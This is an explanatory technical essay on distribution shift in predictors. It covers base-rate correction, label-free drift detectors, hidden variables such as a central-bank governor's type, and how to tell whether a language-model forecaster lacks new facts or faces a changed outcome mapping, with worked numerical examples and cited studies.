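*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier trained in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. Only 0.1% of the patients in its training data have pneumonia, but in January it flags 5% of patients. There may be an outbreak, in which case more patients are ill but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. If so, the outcome mapping has changed, because a doubtful X-ray is now more likely to mean pneumonia. But in this case the mapping changes only because the share of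 patients who are ill has changed, and the share flagged shows by how much.

For example, suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 20% of those who don't. Half of the patients in its training data had the disease, so it flagged 55% of them (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2). Now it flags 34%. If π is the new base rate, the share of patients who have the disease, then

0.34 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

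and π = 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.2.

The next step is to correct each patient's forecast. When the classifier rated a patient at 0.8, the odds of disease were 4 to 1. The base rate then was 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, so the patient's X-ray was four times as likely with the disease as without it. This ratio depends only on p(x|y), which has not changed. The base rate is now 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by four gives 1 to 1, so the correct probability for such a patient is now 0.5.

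Lipton and colleagues get a similar correction by reweighting the old cases and retraining the classifier on them. In this example, each old patient with the disease would count 0.4 times (0.2 / 0.5) and each one without it 1.6 times (0.8 / 0.5). Both methods correct for mapping drift using only old labels and new inputs.

The method also requires that every outcome that occurs now occurred in the training data, and that the classifier flags patients with the disease at a different rate from those without it. A bigger difference makes the estimate more precise. With 100 new patients, chance variation in the number flagged gives the estimated base rate in this example a standard error of about 0.07. If the classifier flagged 50% of patients with the disease and 40% of those without it, the standard error would be about 0.5, too large for the estimate to be useful.

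Lipton and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. It estimated the new base rates well and improved the classifiers. The researchers created the shifts by changing how often each kind of image appeared, so p(x|y) stayed fixed by design.

Outside such tests, it is hard to know that a base-rate shift is what happened. The fall from 55% to 34% could also be an input shift, in which fewer patients have suspicious X-rays but each X-ray means what it always did. Suppose the flag is the only information available. In the training data, 82% of flagged patients and 11% of the others had the disease. The same new data then support two different conclusions:

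| | If p(x\|y) is unchanged | If p(y\|x) is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who now have the disease | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of disease for a flagged patient | 53% | 82% |

Garg and colleagues prove the same point for inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves. The data are identical under both of these assumptions, so any method that correctly estimates a classifier's error under one is wrong under the other.

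Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check, which is to reweight the old cases to match the estimated base rate and see whether the old inputs then resemble the new ones. If they don't, the assumption is false. But they can match even when it's false. In Garg and colleagues' example, the reweighted inputs match the new ones perfectly under either kind of shift.

### Why forecasting is harder than diagnosis

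Base-rate correction suits diagnosis because the disease produces the symptoms. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the way a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common but doesn't change what pneumonia does to a lung. Recognising handwriting has the same structure, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. In both cases the outcome y is the cause and the input x is the effect, so p(x|y) should stay fixed when p(y) changes.

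In forecasting, the inputs usually come before the outcome. High inflation (x), for example, causes the bank to raise rates (y). If we assume that the distribution of a cause is independent of the mechanism that produces its effect, a change in how often inflation is high gives no reason to expect a change in how the bank responds. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that when the inputs are the causes, extra inputs without outcomes do not help estimate the outcome mapping.

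Base-rate correction can give false reassurance when the mapping has changed. Suppose inflation is high before half of the meetings, and the predictor flags a rate rise whenever it is. Under the old governor, the predictor flagged 80% of the meetings that ended in a rise and 20% of those that didn't. Under the new governor it still flags half of all meetings, so the formula gives a base rate of (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5, the same as before. But the bank now raises rates at only 30% of meetings. The correction fails because p(x|y) has changed. Inflation was high before 80% of the old governor's rate rises, but only 67% of the new governor's.

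Sometimes the formula produces an impossible result, so the analyst at least knows that the assumption was wrong. In the earlier example of input shift, the share of meetings preceded by high inflation rose from one in ten to six in ten, while the bank's behaviour stayed the same. Base-rate correction would then estimate that the bank raises rates at 204% of its meetings.

Some forecasting questions are closer to diagnosis. If the members of the bank's committee have already decided, their speeches and press leaks are effects of the decision. Correcting for the base rate might then work, provided that members who have decided on a rise still talk the way such members used to.

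The assumption that causes and mechanisms change separately is also open to doubt in human affairs. Schölkopf and colleagues find it plausible for "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it", but that description doesn't fit a central bank well. Years of high inflation might lead a government to appoint a stricter governor, so that the inputs and the mapping change together.

### When the inputs change too

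Label-free drift detectors depend on this kind of connection because they treat changes in the inputs as a sign that the mapping may have changed. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that such a detector can find input shift, or mapping drift that comes with a change in the inputs, but not mapping drift alone.

Most detectors compare a window of recent inputs with a window of older ones and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than some threshold. The Discriminative Drift Detector, or D3, trains a classifier to tell the recent inputs from the older ones. If the classifier can do this reliably, the inputs must have changed.

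*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) tested seven detectors on eleven streams of real data. Only one stream had both stable periods and changes at known times. It contained 52,848 recordings of trapped insects' wing beats, with five abrupt changes. Experimenters had altered the temperature, which changed how fast the insects beat their wings.

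The main measure was the average time between false alarms divided by the average time to detect a change, multiplied by the share of changes detected. D3 had by far the best score, 104.6, because it went about 20,700 recordings between false alarms, but it missed three of the five changes. A detector called BNDM caught all five, after an average of 146 recordings, but it gave a false alarm about every 4,900 recordings and scored only 33.7. A developer who most fears missing a change would therefore prefer BNDM. These are best-case figures, since they come from the settings that scored best for each detector on this stream.

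The insect stream is an easy case for a method that monitors inputs, because temperature directly affects the wing beats. It provides little evidence of how often a change in human behaviour would show up in a forecaster's inputs.

For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the detectors indirectly, by the accuracy of a classifier that was retrained from scratch after each alarm. This measure favoured detectors that gave many alarms, up to a point, while the gain in accuracy per alarm favoured those that gave few. Although the detectors needed no labels to give an alarm, the classifier needed them to retrain, and it learned from the true label of every case soon after predicting it.

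Lukats and colleagues also found most of the standard artificial streams unsuitable for testing the detectors, because they change the rule that assigns labels without changing the inputs, and no label-free detector can detect that. They built two new streams in which the inputs changed as well, with 30 changes in each. Four of the seven detectors, at their best settings, detected every change in both streams.

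*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) addresses the shortage of known change points in another way, by inserting artificial changes into seven real streams. One type of change swaps class labels but leaves the inputs the same. A detector that saw only the inputs would miss it, just as it would miss Solozobov's reversed loan outcomes.

False alarms are as serious a problem as missed changes. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) describes a web shop that predicts which customers will leave from their ages and recent page visits. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers become younger, but the predictor still works. If a competitor advertises to young people, the shop's young customers change how often they visit and become more likely to leave than predicted. The inputs shift in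 both cases, but only the competitor's campaign changes the mapping, and a detector without labels can't distinguish the two.

In the Lending Club data, the monitor of loan applications was above its alarm threshold in every year from 2009, even before Solozobov altered anything, and all four monitors were above theirs from 2012. Borrowers and lending standards had changed a great deal since 2008. When Solozobov added random noise to the applications, the monitors gave the same readings whether or not some of the outcomes had also been reversed. Solozobov also cites a 2022 study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every test for a change in the inputs was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

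Some methods try to estimate how accurate a predictor still is. Garg and colleagues' method starts from old cases with known labels. If the predictor was wrong on 10% of them, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of them fell below. The share of new cases below that level is the estimate of the new error rate. The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets. Many of the shifts in these tests came from corrupted images, such as blurred ones, or from new varieties of a familiar object, which change how a thing looks but leave its correct label the same. In the example of the two governors, the inputs and the predictor's confidence are the same in both worlds, so the method would give the old error rate in both.

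Leest and colleagues propose getting the missing assumption from business experts, who describe in advance the events that might break the predictor and how each would alter the inputs. When the inputs shift, software calculates which of these events best fits the new data. In simulations, it identified events more accurately when the experts' estimates were close to the truth, or when the experts were rightly unsure of them. But the software identifies an event only from its effect on the inputs. The experts have to judge whether that event changes the mapping, and they can check their judgement only against past cases with known outcomes.

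## When a missing variable explains the changed mapping

The change of governor counted as mapping drift only because inflation was the predictor's only input. If the governor's attitude to inflation had also been an input, the outcome mapping would have stayed the same, and the predictor would have needed only news about the new governor.

### Averaging over a hidden variable

A hidden variable, z, is something that affects the outcome but is absent from the predictor's inputs. Among cases with inputs x, the chance of a particular z together with outcome y is p_t(z|x) · p_t(y|x, z). Adding this up over every value of z gives the total chance of y. If p_t(y|x, z) stays the same over time, we can drop its t, and the outcome mapping is

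p_t(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) · p_t(z|x)

This is a weighted average. Each p(y|x, z) is the chance of the outcome for one value of z, and its weight is the share of cases with inputs x that have that value. The average can change only if the weights change.

Suppose a predictor covers many central banks, and its only input is whether inflation is high. When inflation is high, strict governors raise rates with probability 0.8 and lenient ones with probability 0.4. If 90% of governors are strict, the right forecast is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and the predictor learns this figure from past meetings. Then a wave of new appointments leaves only 30% of governors strict. The right forecast falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, although strict and lenient governors are each as likely to raise rates as before.

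Suppose the predictor also has each governor's type as an input. It has learned 0.8 for strict governors and 0.4 for lenient ones, and both figures are still right. Lenient governors have become more common, which is only input shift. If the predictor's record for one bank still lists a strict governor who has since been replaced by a lenient one, it will forecast 0.8 instead of 0.4. A news report can correct this stale knowledge.

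The table gives the expected squared error of three predictors at high inflation, where lower is better.

| Predictor | 90% of governors strict | 30% of governors strict |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 0.76 | 0.182 | 0.307 |
| Sees only inflation, refitted to recent outcomes | 0.182 | 0.250 |
| Also knows each governor's type | 0.168 | 0.216 |

Knowing the type helps more than refitting to recent outcomes, because the predictor can then give different forecasts for different banks. But before the new appointments, knowing the type lowered the error by only 0.014, so a developer who chose inputs by how much they improved past forecasts might have left the type out.

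The predictor still needs old outcome labels from both kinds of governor. If every governor in its training data had been strict, it could not have learned the 0.4. It also needs the new governor's type, which may be unclear at first, as it was with Kevin Warsh at the Fed. While the type is unclear, the predictor has to average over the types again, with weights estimated from the governor's past speeches and votes.

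The formula also applies when z affects the inputs. For example, patients with severe disease may be more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become more common, the link between treatment and recovery changes even though the treatment works as well as before. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) call this "confounder drift" in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* and distinguish it from "target drift", in which the process that produces the outcome has changed.

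A missing variable and a changed mapping can look identical in data that contain only x and y. Butler, Riley and colleagues point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) that a change in which cases get recorded can look the same too, although each cause needs a different remedy. One of their examples is a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from whether a patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A prescription is a strong sign that severe dementia is near if the clinic prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms, but a much weaker sign if the clinic prescribes it early. Here the missing variable z is the clinic's prescribing policy, which a developer could find out by asking.

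### Hidden context

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, attribute concept drift to a "hidden context" that changes what the visible inputs mean. For example, mild weather means different things in Siberia and Central Africa, and rules for predicting the weather can vary with the season.

One practical example is a program that moved work from overloaded computers to idle ones. Its only input was the length of each computer's queues. Whether a queue of a given length meant the computer was overloaded depended on the kind of jobs in it, such as how much memory they needed. The program had no information about that, so the right rule seemed to change whenever the mix of jobs did.

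Widmer and Kubat designed their FLORA learning programs to adapt to a changed mapping without finding the missing variable. The programs kept a window of recent examples and received the correct answer after every prediction. When a program's accuracy fell, it treated this as a possible sign of a new context and discarded some of its older examples. One version also stored the rules it had learned in earlier contexts and tried them again when the context seemed to change.

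Storing old rules can greatly reduce the number of labels a predictor needs. Suppose a new governor of unknown type raises rates at two of the first five meetings with high inflation. The chance of a rise, estimated from those meetings alone, is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.22. But if the predictor has stored one rule for strict governors and another for lenient ones, it only has to infer which applies. A lenient governor is almost seven times as likely as a strict one to produce this record, so if both types were equally likely at the start, the chance that the governor is lenient is now 87%.

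### Missing variables in census data

Researchers can't easily measure how often a missing variable explains real mapping drift, because they can't test variables they don't have. The best evidence comes from models that work in one place and fail in another. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a test called WhyShift from five datasets in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Three came from a US census survey and recorded whether people earned over $50,000, had moved house in the past year or had public health insurance. The other two recorded whether a traffic accident was severe and whether a taxi ride took more than 30 minutes.

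Researchers trained models on data from one place and tested them on data from another. They then used a statistical method to divide the lost accuracy into the part due to changed inputs and the part due to a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. The table shows six pairs of training and test locations, which they chose to represent a range of cases.

| Training data | Test data | Outcome | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to mapping drift |
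|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% |
| California | Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi | Hawaii | Moved house | 8.3 | 82% |
| Nebraska | Louisiana | Public insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California | Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% |
| New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | Public insurance | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues report that mapping drift was the main cause of the accuracy loss in about 80% of 169 pairs whose accuracy fell by more than eight points. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 87.2%. It is unclear how many pairs passed the eight-point cutoff, because the paper also gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs in its main comparisons, including the New York pair that lost only 6.4 points. On either figure, mapping drift was the main problem in most pairs. A revised version, *On the Need of a Modeling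 Language for Distribution Shifts*, again finds mapping drift to be the most common kind of shift, but it reanalyzes the same kind of data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain the changed mapping, and they tested this for California and Puerto Rico. The income model was wrong most often for college graduates in fields such as business, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. The researchers therefore added each person's English proficiency, taken from the census survey, to the inputs. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The new input hardly changed the model's accuracy in California, much as the governor's type made little difference while almost all governors were strict.

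The formula predicts this if English proficiency was the hidden variable. But adding it did not significantly improve the California models when tested in South Dakota. A variable can explain drift only where its distribution has changed, and the difference between South Dakota and California is presumably something else.

In another example, from Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a model trained in West Virginia to predict employment did worse in Maryland because it didn't use people's education. A missing variable caused most of the drop in performance in both examples, but two examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

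The Puerto Rico example also depended on new outcome labels. The researchers used them to find which people the model misjudged, which helped them identify language as the missing variable. A model trained only on Californian outcomes could then use that variable. A developer may therefore need some recent outcomes to discover a hidden variable, even if the repaired predictor doesn't have to train on them.

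### Written context and a few labels

A developer could give the predictor a written description of the new setting, hoping it includes the relevant facts, instead of searching for each missing variable. Zeng, Liu and colleagues tried this on the three census tasks in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). They trained models on each of 51 US states and territories and tested them on each of the other 50, for 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all.

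They first wrote each person's record as plain text, with phrases such as "The [feature name] is [value]". A language model turned the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and a small neural network learned to predict the outcome from it. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make the embedding more informative than the original table. In some runs, the network also received an embedding of a passage about the state, taken from Wikipedia's account of its economy or generated by GPT-4.

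For the 500 pairs with the strongest mapping drift in each task, embeddings of the records raised the network's average F1 score by 2.4 points on income and 9.9 points on moving house, but lowered it on public insurance.

Without further training, the passages about the states improved the income forecasts but worsened the forecasts of who had moved house. This doesn't show that written context is useless, because each network trained on people from only one state. Everyone in its training data had the same passage attached, so the network could not learn how a different passage should change the forecast. A predictor that had only seen strict governors would have the same problem if told that the new one is lenient.

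A small number of outcome labels from the new state helped more reliably. Zeng and colleagues trained the networks further on 32 labelled people from that state. On public insurance, this raised the average F1 score by 1.2 points across all pairs and by 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the strongest mapping drift. Adding the Wikipedia passage raised the average across all pairs by another 1.4 points.

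Even the networks without this further training had used 32 labels from the new state, because the researchers needed them to choose settings such as the learning rate. The experiment therefore measures what a second set of 32 labels added, not how effective written context is with no new labels. The researchers also tried using all 64 labels to choose the settings. Keeping half of them for training worked much better for public insurance and moving house, but made little difference for income.

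A current language model might use written context better than these networks did, because it has already been trained on text about many kinds of places and institutions. *Context is Key* (2024) tested forecasts of numerical series in which every task required both written information and past figures. Prompting a language model with both worked better than any other method in the test, although the models had serious failings. The benchmark shows that models can apply facts from a text to a forecast, but its writers chose those facts because they were relevant. A developer who gives a model a month of news can't be sure that it contains the relevant facts.

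### Places and dates

Almost all of these results compare places, so they are only indirect evidence about how a predictor goes out of date. Puerto Rico and California differ in language, wages and living costs, and one state is unlikely to change that much in a few years.

The table's only comparison over time shows the opposite pattern. When Liu and colleagues trained models on New York data from 2010 and tested them on data from 2017, only 13% of the lost accuracy came from mapping drift. They found that input shift was prominent only in comparisons over time, but those comparisons all concerned public health insurance. They are therefore weak evidence about outcomes such as interest rates, where a single appointment can change the mapping overnight.

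Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, attribute changes over time to hidden variables such as new policies, updated equipment and the seasons, but they didn't measure how much of the drift such variables cause. Their method takes the date as an input, which stands in for every hidden variable at once. If the date is part of x, the outcome mapping can't drift, because any change over time is already part of the mapping.

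This doesn't remove the need for new information, because the predictor has no outcomes from next month and can only assume that some pattern in the earlier outcomes will continue. Helli and colleagues trained a model on millions of artificial datasets in which the relations between variables shifted over time, so that it would learn to recognise and extend such patterns. On 18 test datasets, eight of them artificial, its average accuracy on later periods was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest existing method. This is useful when the mapping changes gradually or with the seasons, but it would not help a predictor foresee what a newly appointed governor will do.

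### Estimating a hidden variable from its traces

Sometimes nobody records z directly, but it leaves traces in other data. Suppose 70% of strict governors give a speech warning about inflation before a meeting at which inflation is high, and 20% of lenient ones do. When 90% of governors were strict, 65% of these meetings followed such a speech. Now only 35% do. If π is the new share of strict governors, then

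0.35 = 0.7π + 0.2(1 − π)

and π = 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. The predictor can then work out the new average forecast of 0.52 without seeing any new rate decisions. This is the same calculation as the correction for a changed base rate of disease, but with the hidden variable in place of the outcome. It is consistent with the proof that inputs alone can't reveal an arbitrary change in the mapping, because it assumes that only the mix of governors has changed.

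The speech also helps forecast outcomes for individual banks. If speeches matter only as a sign of the governor's type, a governor who gave a warning now has a 60% chance of being strict, and the forecast for that bank is 0.64, compared with about 0.46 if the governor gave no warning.

In this example, the old data included each governor's type. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar correction is possible even if nobody has ever observed z. The old data must then include a proxy, which is a noisy sign of z. For example, a patient's region may be a proxy for income. The old data must also include a "concept", an intermediate fact that carries the influence of the inputs on the outcome, such as a doctor's summary of the test results. Given these and some further conditions, new inputs without outcomes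 are enough to find the new mapping.

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) relaxes some of those conditions but requires the proxy in the new data as well. Its approach can also work without the concept if outcome labels are available from several earlier settings with different mixes of z. For example, if z has five possible values, it needs at least five such settings.

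These methods depend on strong assumptions about how the variables affect one another. In the example, if lenient governors began giving more warnings, perhaps to reassure the public, the calculation would overestimate the share of strict governors. Checking for that would require knowing some governors' types or seeing their decisions.

### When outcome labels are still needed

A hidden variable can be impossible to recover from the records, as in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. As Butler and colleagues note, the disease had no code in the standard international list of diagnoses until April 2020. Before then, hospitals recorded cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A predictor that read only those codes could not distinguish the new disease from the old ones, although a doctor's notes might have contained clues.

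Barboza and colleagues point out that when such a variable is unobserved, the data can't establish that only its distribution has changed. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a method that calculates, for a given strength of the missing variables, a limit on how badly a language model could perform in the new setting. But inferring how strong those variables are requires outcome labels from that setting.

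Giving COVID-19 its own code made the variable visible, but a predictor still had no past patients with that code to learn from. Alabdulmohsin et al. and Tsai et al. both have to assume that every value of z in the new data also occurred in the old data. If a value is new, p(y|x, z) is unknown for it, and knowing z exactly doesn't help. For example, a central bank might appoint a governor who ignores inflation and tries to keep the exchange rate stable. News reports could describe this policy accurately, but a predictor trained only on strict and lenient governors would have no figure for this one.

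A language model might find a precedent elsewhere, such as a central bank in another country that has followed the same policy for years. This would be better than nothing, but it is a reliable guide only if the two banks behave alike under the same policy. The census experiments give reason to doubt that a mapping from one place will hold in another.

Finally, p(y|x, z) can itself change. After a banking crisis, strict governors might become more cautious and raise rates only 60% of the time when inflation is high. A predictor given every governor's type would still forecast 0.8. Treating the crisis as another hidden variable and adding it to the inputs would help only if the predictor had already learned from outcomes after similar crises.

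Even here, text can occasionally replace outcomes if someone has written down the new rule. Butler and colleagues describe how doctors changed the definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on organ failure. The same patient could have sepsis under one definition and not the other, so a model trained on the old diagnoses would be out of date. A language model that read the new definition could apply it to a patient's current test results without learning from new diagnoses. Predicting which patients will meet the definition next week is harder, because that depends on how often patients with today's test results go on to develop organ failure, which isn't part of the definition. If the old records don't include the measurements needed to work that out, the predictor has to learn it from new outcomes.

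## How to tell which kind of staleness a predictor has

When a predictor's forecasts get worse, its operator can look for the cause by making one repair at a time. The operator first supplies the missing facts and measures how much error remains, then refits a copy of the predictor to a sample of current outcome labels and measures how much the remaining error falls. New labels can partly make up for missing facts, so an operator who refits first may mistake missing facts for a changed outcome mapping.

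### Old and new facts, old and new labels

The full test compares four versions of one predictor, one for each combination of old or new facts and old or new labels. Suppose a predictor covers many central banks, and inflation is high before half of their meetings. As before, it forecasts a rate rise with probability 0.8 when inflation is high and 0.2 when it is low.

The table gives each version's expected squared error in three situations. With stale knowledge, the predictor's old inflation figure is wrong before 20% of meetings, too high as often as too low. With mapping drift, banks now raise rates only 40% of the time when inflation is high.

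| Version | Stale knowledge only | Mapping drift only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old facts, old labels | 0.232 | 0.280 | 0.304 |
| New facts, old labels | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| Old facts, new labels | 0.218 | 0.200 | 0.206 |
| New facts, new labels | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

New facts completely fix a predictor whose only fault is stale knowledge, and adding new labels after that doesn't improve it further. If the only fault is mapping drift, new facts make no difference, but new labels lower the error from 0.280 to 0.200.

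In the first column, new labels lower the error slightly even without new facts. Refitting adjusts the predictor for its unreliable inflation figures, so it forecasts 0.68 instead of 0.8 when those figures are high. An operator who saw only this improvement might conclude that the banks had changed their behaviour.

Rate decisions are uncertain even to a predictor with the right facts and the right mapping, so every version has some error. Of the error left after the first step, only the part that new labels remove can be mapping drift, and some of that part may be input shift.

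*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) has scores in nearly this form, broken down by the year of the pretraining text, the year of the labels and the year of the test. Its tasks, such as identifying which news outlet published an article, don't test forecasting.

### Finding and supplying the missing facts

A language model's stated training cutoff suggests which facts it lacks, but that date can be too early or too late. *LLMLagBench* found that GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge of the news dropped sharply after September 2023, although OpenAI gives a cutoff of July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge dropped moderately in February 2023 and steeply in December 2024. An operator who trusts the stated date for such a model can mistake errors caused by missing facts for mapping drift.

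A model may also have information about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. It responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

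Remembered answers can make a predictor look much better than it is. When *WorldReasoner* (2026) excluded questions that opened before the model's cutoff, the accuracy of the two DeepSeek V4 models fell by 7.1 and 10.6 percentage points.

An operator can also ask the model directly about past events. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket that had closed in 2023 and 2024. For each question they scored, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model remembered those. Each of the ten that the model confidently got wrong was associated with a squared error on the scored question about 0.02 higher than if it had remembered the event partly correctly. Each one it could not recall was associated with an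 increase of only about 0.007. This suggests that false memories reduce accuracy more than missing ones do.

The evidence about real forecasts is weaker. The paper describes its main comparison as a test on events after the models' cutoffs, but the sample size and the appendix indicate that it used the questions from 2023 and 2024, whose answers the models may have known. For questions still open, Bhaskara and colleagues used market prices in place of outcomes. Better recall was associated with a smaller squared distance from the market price, but they found no significant link with a logarithmic measure. They also note that more training data on a topic may improve both recall and forecasts.

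Recall tests are still an easy way to find topics on which a model needs new facts, and they require no recent outcomes. But they can't detect mapping drift, because a model could remember every decision the old governor made and still wrongly forecast 0.8 for the new one.

When the operator supplies the missing facts, they must come from before the event. Otherwise the test measures reading comprehension, as it did when Daily Oracle gave its models the article containing the answer. Later information is hard to keep out of a search, even one limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting the results to January–September 2024, and found a page about its Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.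 In the second case, the pages may have had the right dates, but the search engine probably ranked them using information from after the cutoff.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model scored 0.72 without search and 0.81 with it on multiple-choice questions about research published after the model's cutoff. When search was limited by date, it scored 0.70. The improvement therefore depended on pages from after the date limit, which probably included some of the answers.

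### Checking the mapping with a few labels

Once the facts are current, a small number of outcomes can show whether the mapping has changed. Suppose the predictor gives each of twenty events a probability of 0.8. If that probability is right, about 16 of them should happen, with a standard error of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 1.8. If the true chance has fallen to 0.4, only about 8 will happen, which is about four and a half standard errors below 16. If 0.8 were correct, 8 or fewer would happen in only about one in 10,000 such samples.

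The same twenty cases are not enough to retrain the predictor well. The estimate of the new chance from them is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.11, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 600 cases for a single kind of input. A predictor with many kinds of input would need enough cases of each kind, or some assumption about how the kinds are related.

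Smaller changes take more cases to detect. If the chance had fallen only from 0.8 to 0.7, the operator would need about 256 cases for the expected shortfall to reach four standard errors. Even twenty cases would take two and a half years at a bank with eight meetings a year, so the operator might have to combine cases from several banks and assume that the banks had changed in the same way.

If the forecasts differ, the operator can add up the probabilities to get the expected number of events and compare this with the number that happened. The operator has to do this separately for meetings with high and low inflation, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Suppose banks now raised rates at 40% of high-inflation meetings and 60% of low-inflation meetings. If half of the meetings had high inflation, the total would match the old forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2.

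The sample can also mislead when some answers can be confirmed earlier than others. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only in 2036. A sample of questions that have already resolved will contain too many events that happened, so a good predictor's probabilities will seem too low. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset they examined had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

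### Splitting a rise in loss

With a larger sample of current labels, the operator can estimate how much of the drop in performance comes from mapping drift and how much from input shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares the predictor's loss, meaning any measure of its error on each case, in an old period P and a new period Q.

Let R_P(x) be the average loss on old cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) the average loss on new cases with the same inputs. The two can only be compared for inputs that occur in both periods. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared mix of inputs, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the old and new periods, its weight in S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The rise in loss is then

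E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E_P, E_S and E_Q are averages over the old, shared and new mixes of inputs. The middle term is the effect of mapping drift, because it changes the mapping while holding the inputs fixed. The other two terms are effects of input shift.

Suppose the average loss has risen by 0.15, from 0.10 to 0.25:

| Mix of inputs | Mapping | Average loss |
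|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.10 |
| Shared | Old | 0.13 |
| Shared | New | 0.22 |
| New | New | 0.25 |

The first 0.03 arises because inputs common to both periods were already harder to predict than the average old case. The next 0.09, or 60% of the rise, comes from mapping drift. The last 0.03 comes from inputs that are common now but were rare or absent before.

To estimate the two middle rows, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, they weight every case by the classifier's probability that it came from the other period. Cases that could plausibly belong to either period then count most.

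They tested the method on models that predicted whether people in US census data had jobs, using shifts whose causes they knew. One test used the West Virginia model that did worse in Maryland because its inputs didn't include education. In another, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and in a third it contained too many of them. Both of these models were tested on people of all ages. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

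| Cause | Harder familiar inputs | Mapping drift | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education withheld | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method identified mapping drift in the first test and input shift in the others, and the matching repair raised accuracy in each. In the first test, adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70% without training on Maryland's outcomes. In the second, training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third, giving older people in the existing data more weight raised it from 69% to 80%. Liu and colleagues later used this method for the WhyShift comparisons between places.

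The split between input shift and mapping drift depends on how the operator describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues also studied satellite images, using features extracted by a neural network. With ordinary training, almost all of the lost accuracy came from input shift. A second training method, which made the features of old and new images look alike, reduced the loss from input shift. But mapping drift then reduced accuracy by 5.3 points, so the total loss was almost the same as with ordinary training.

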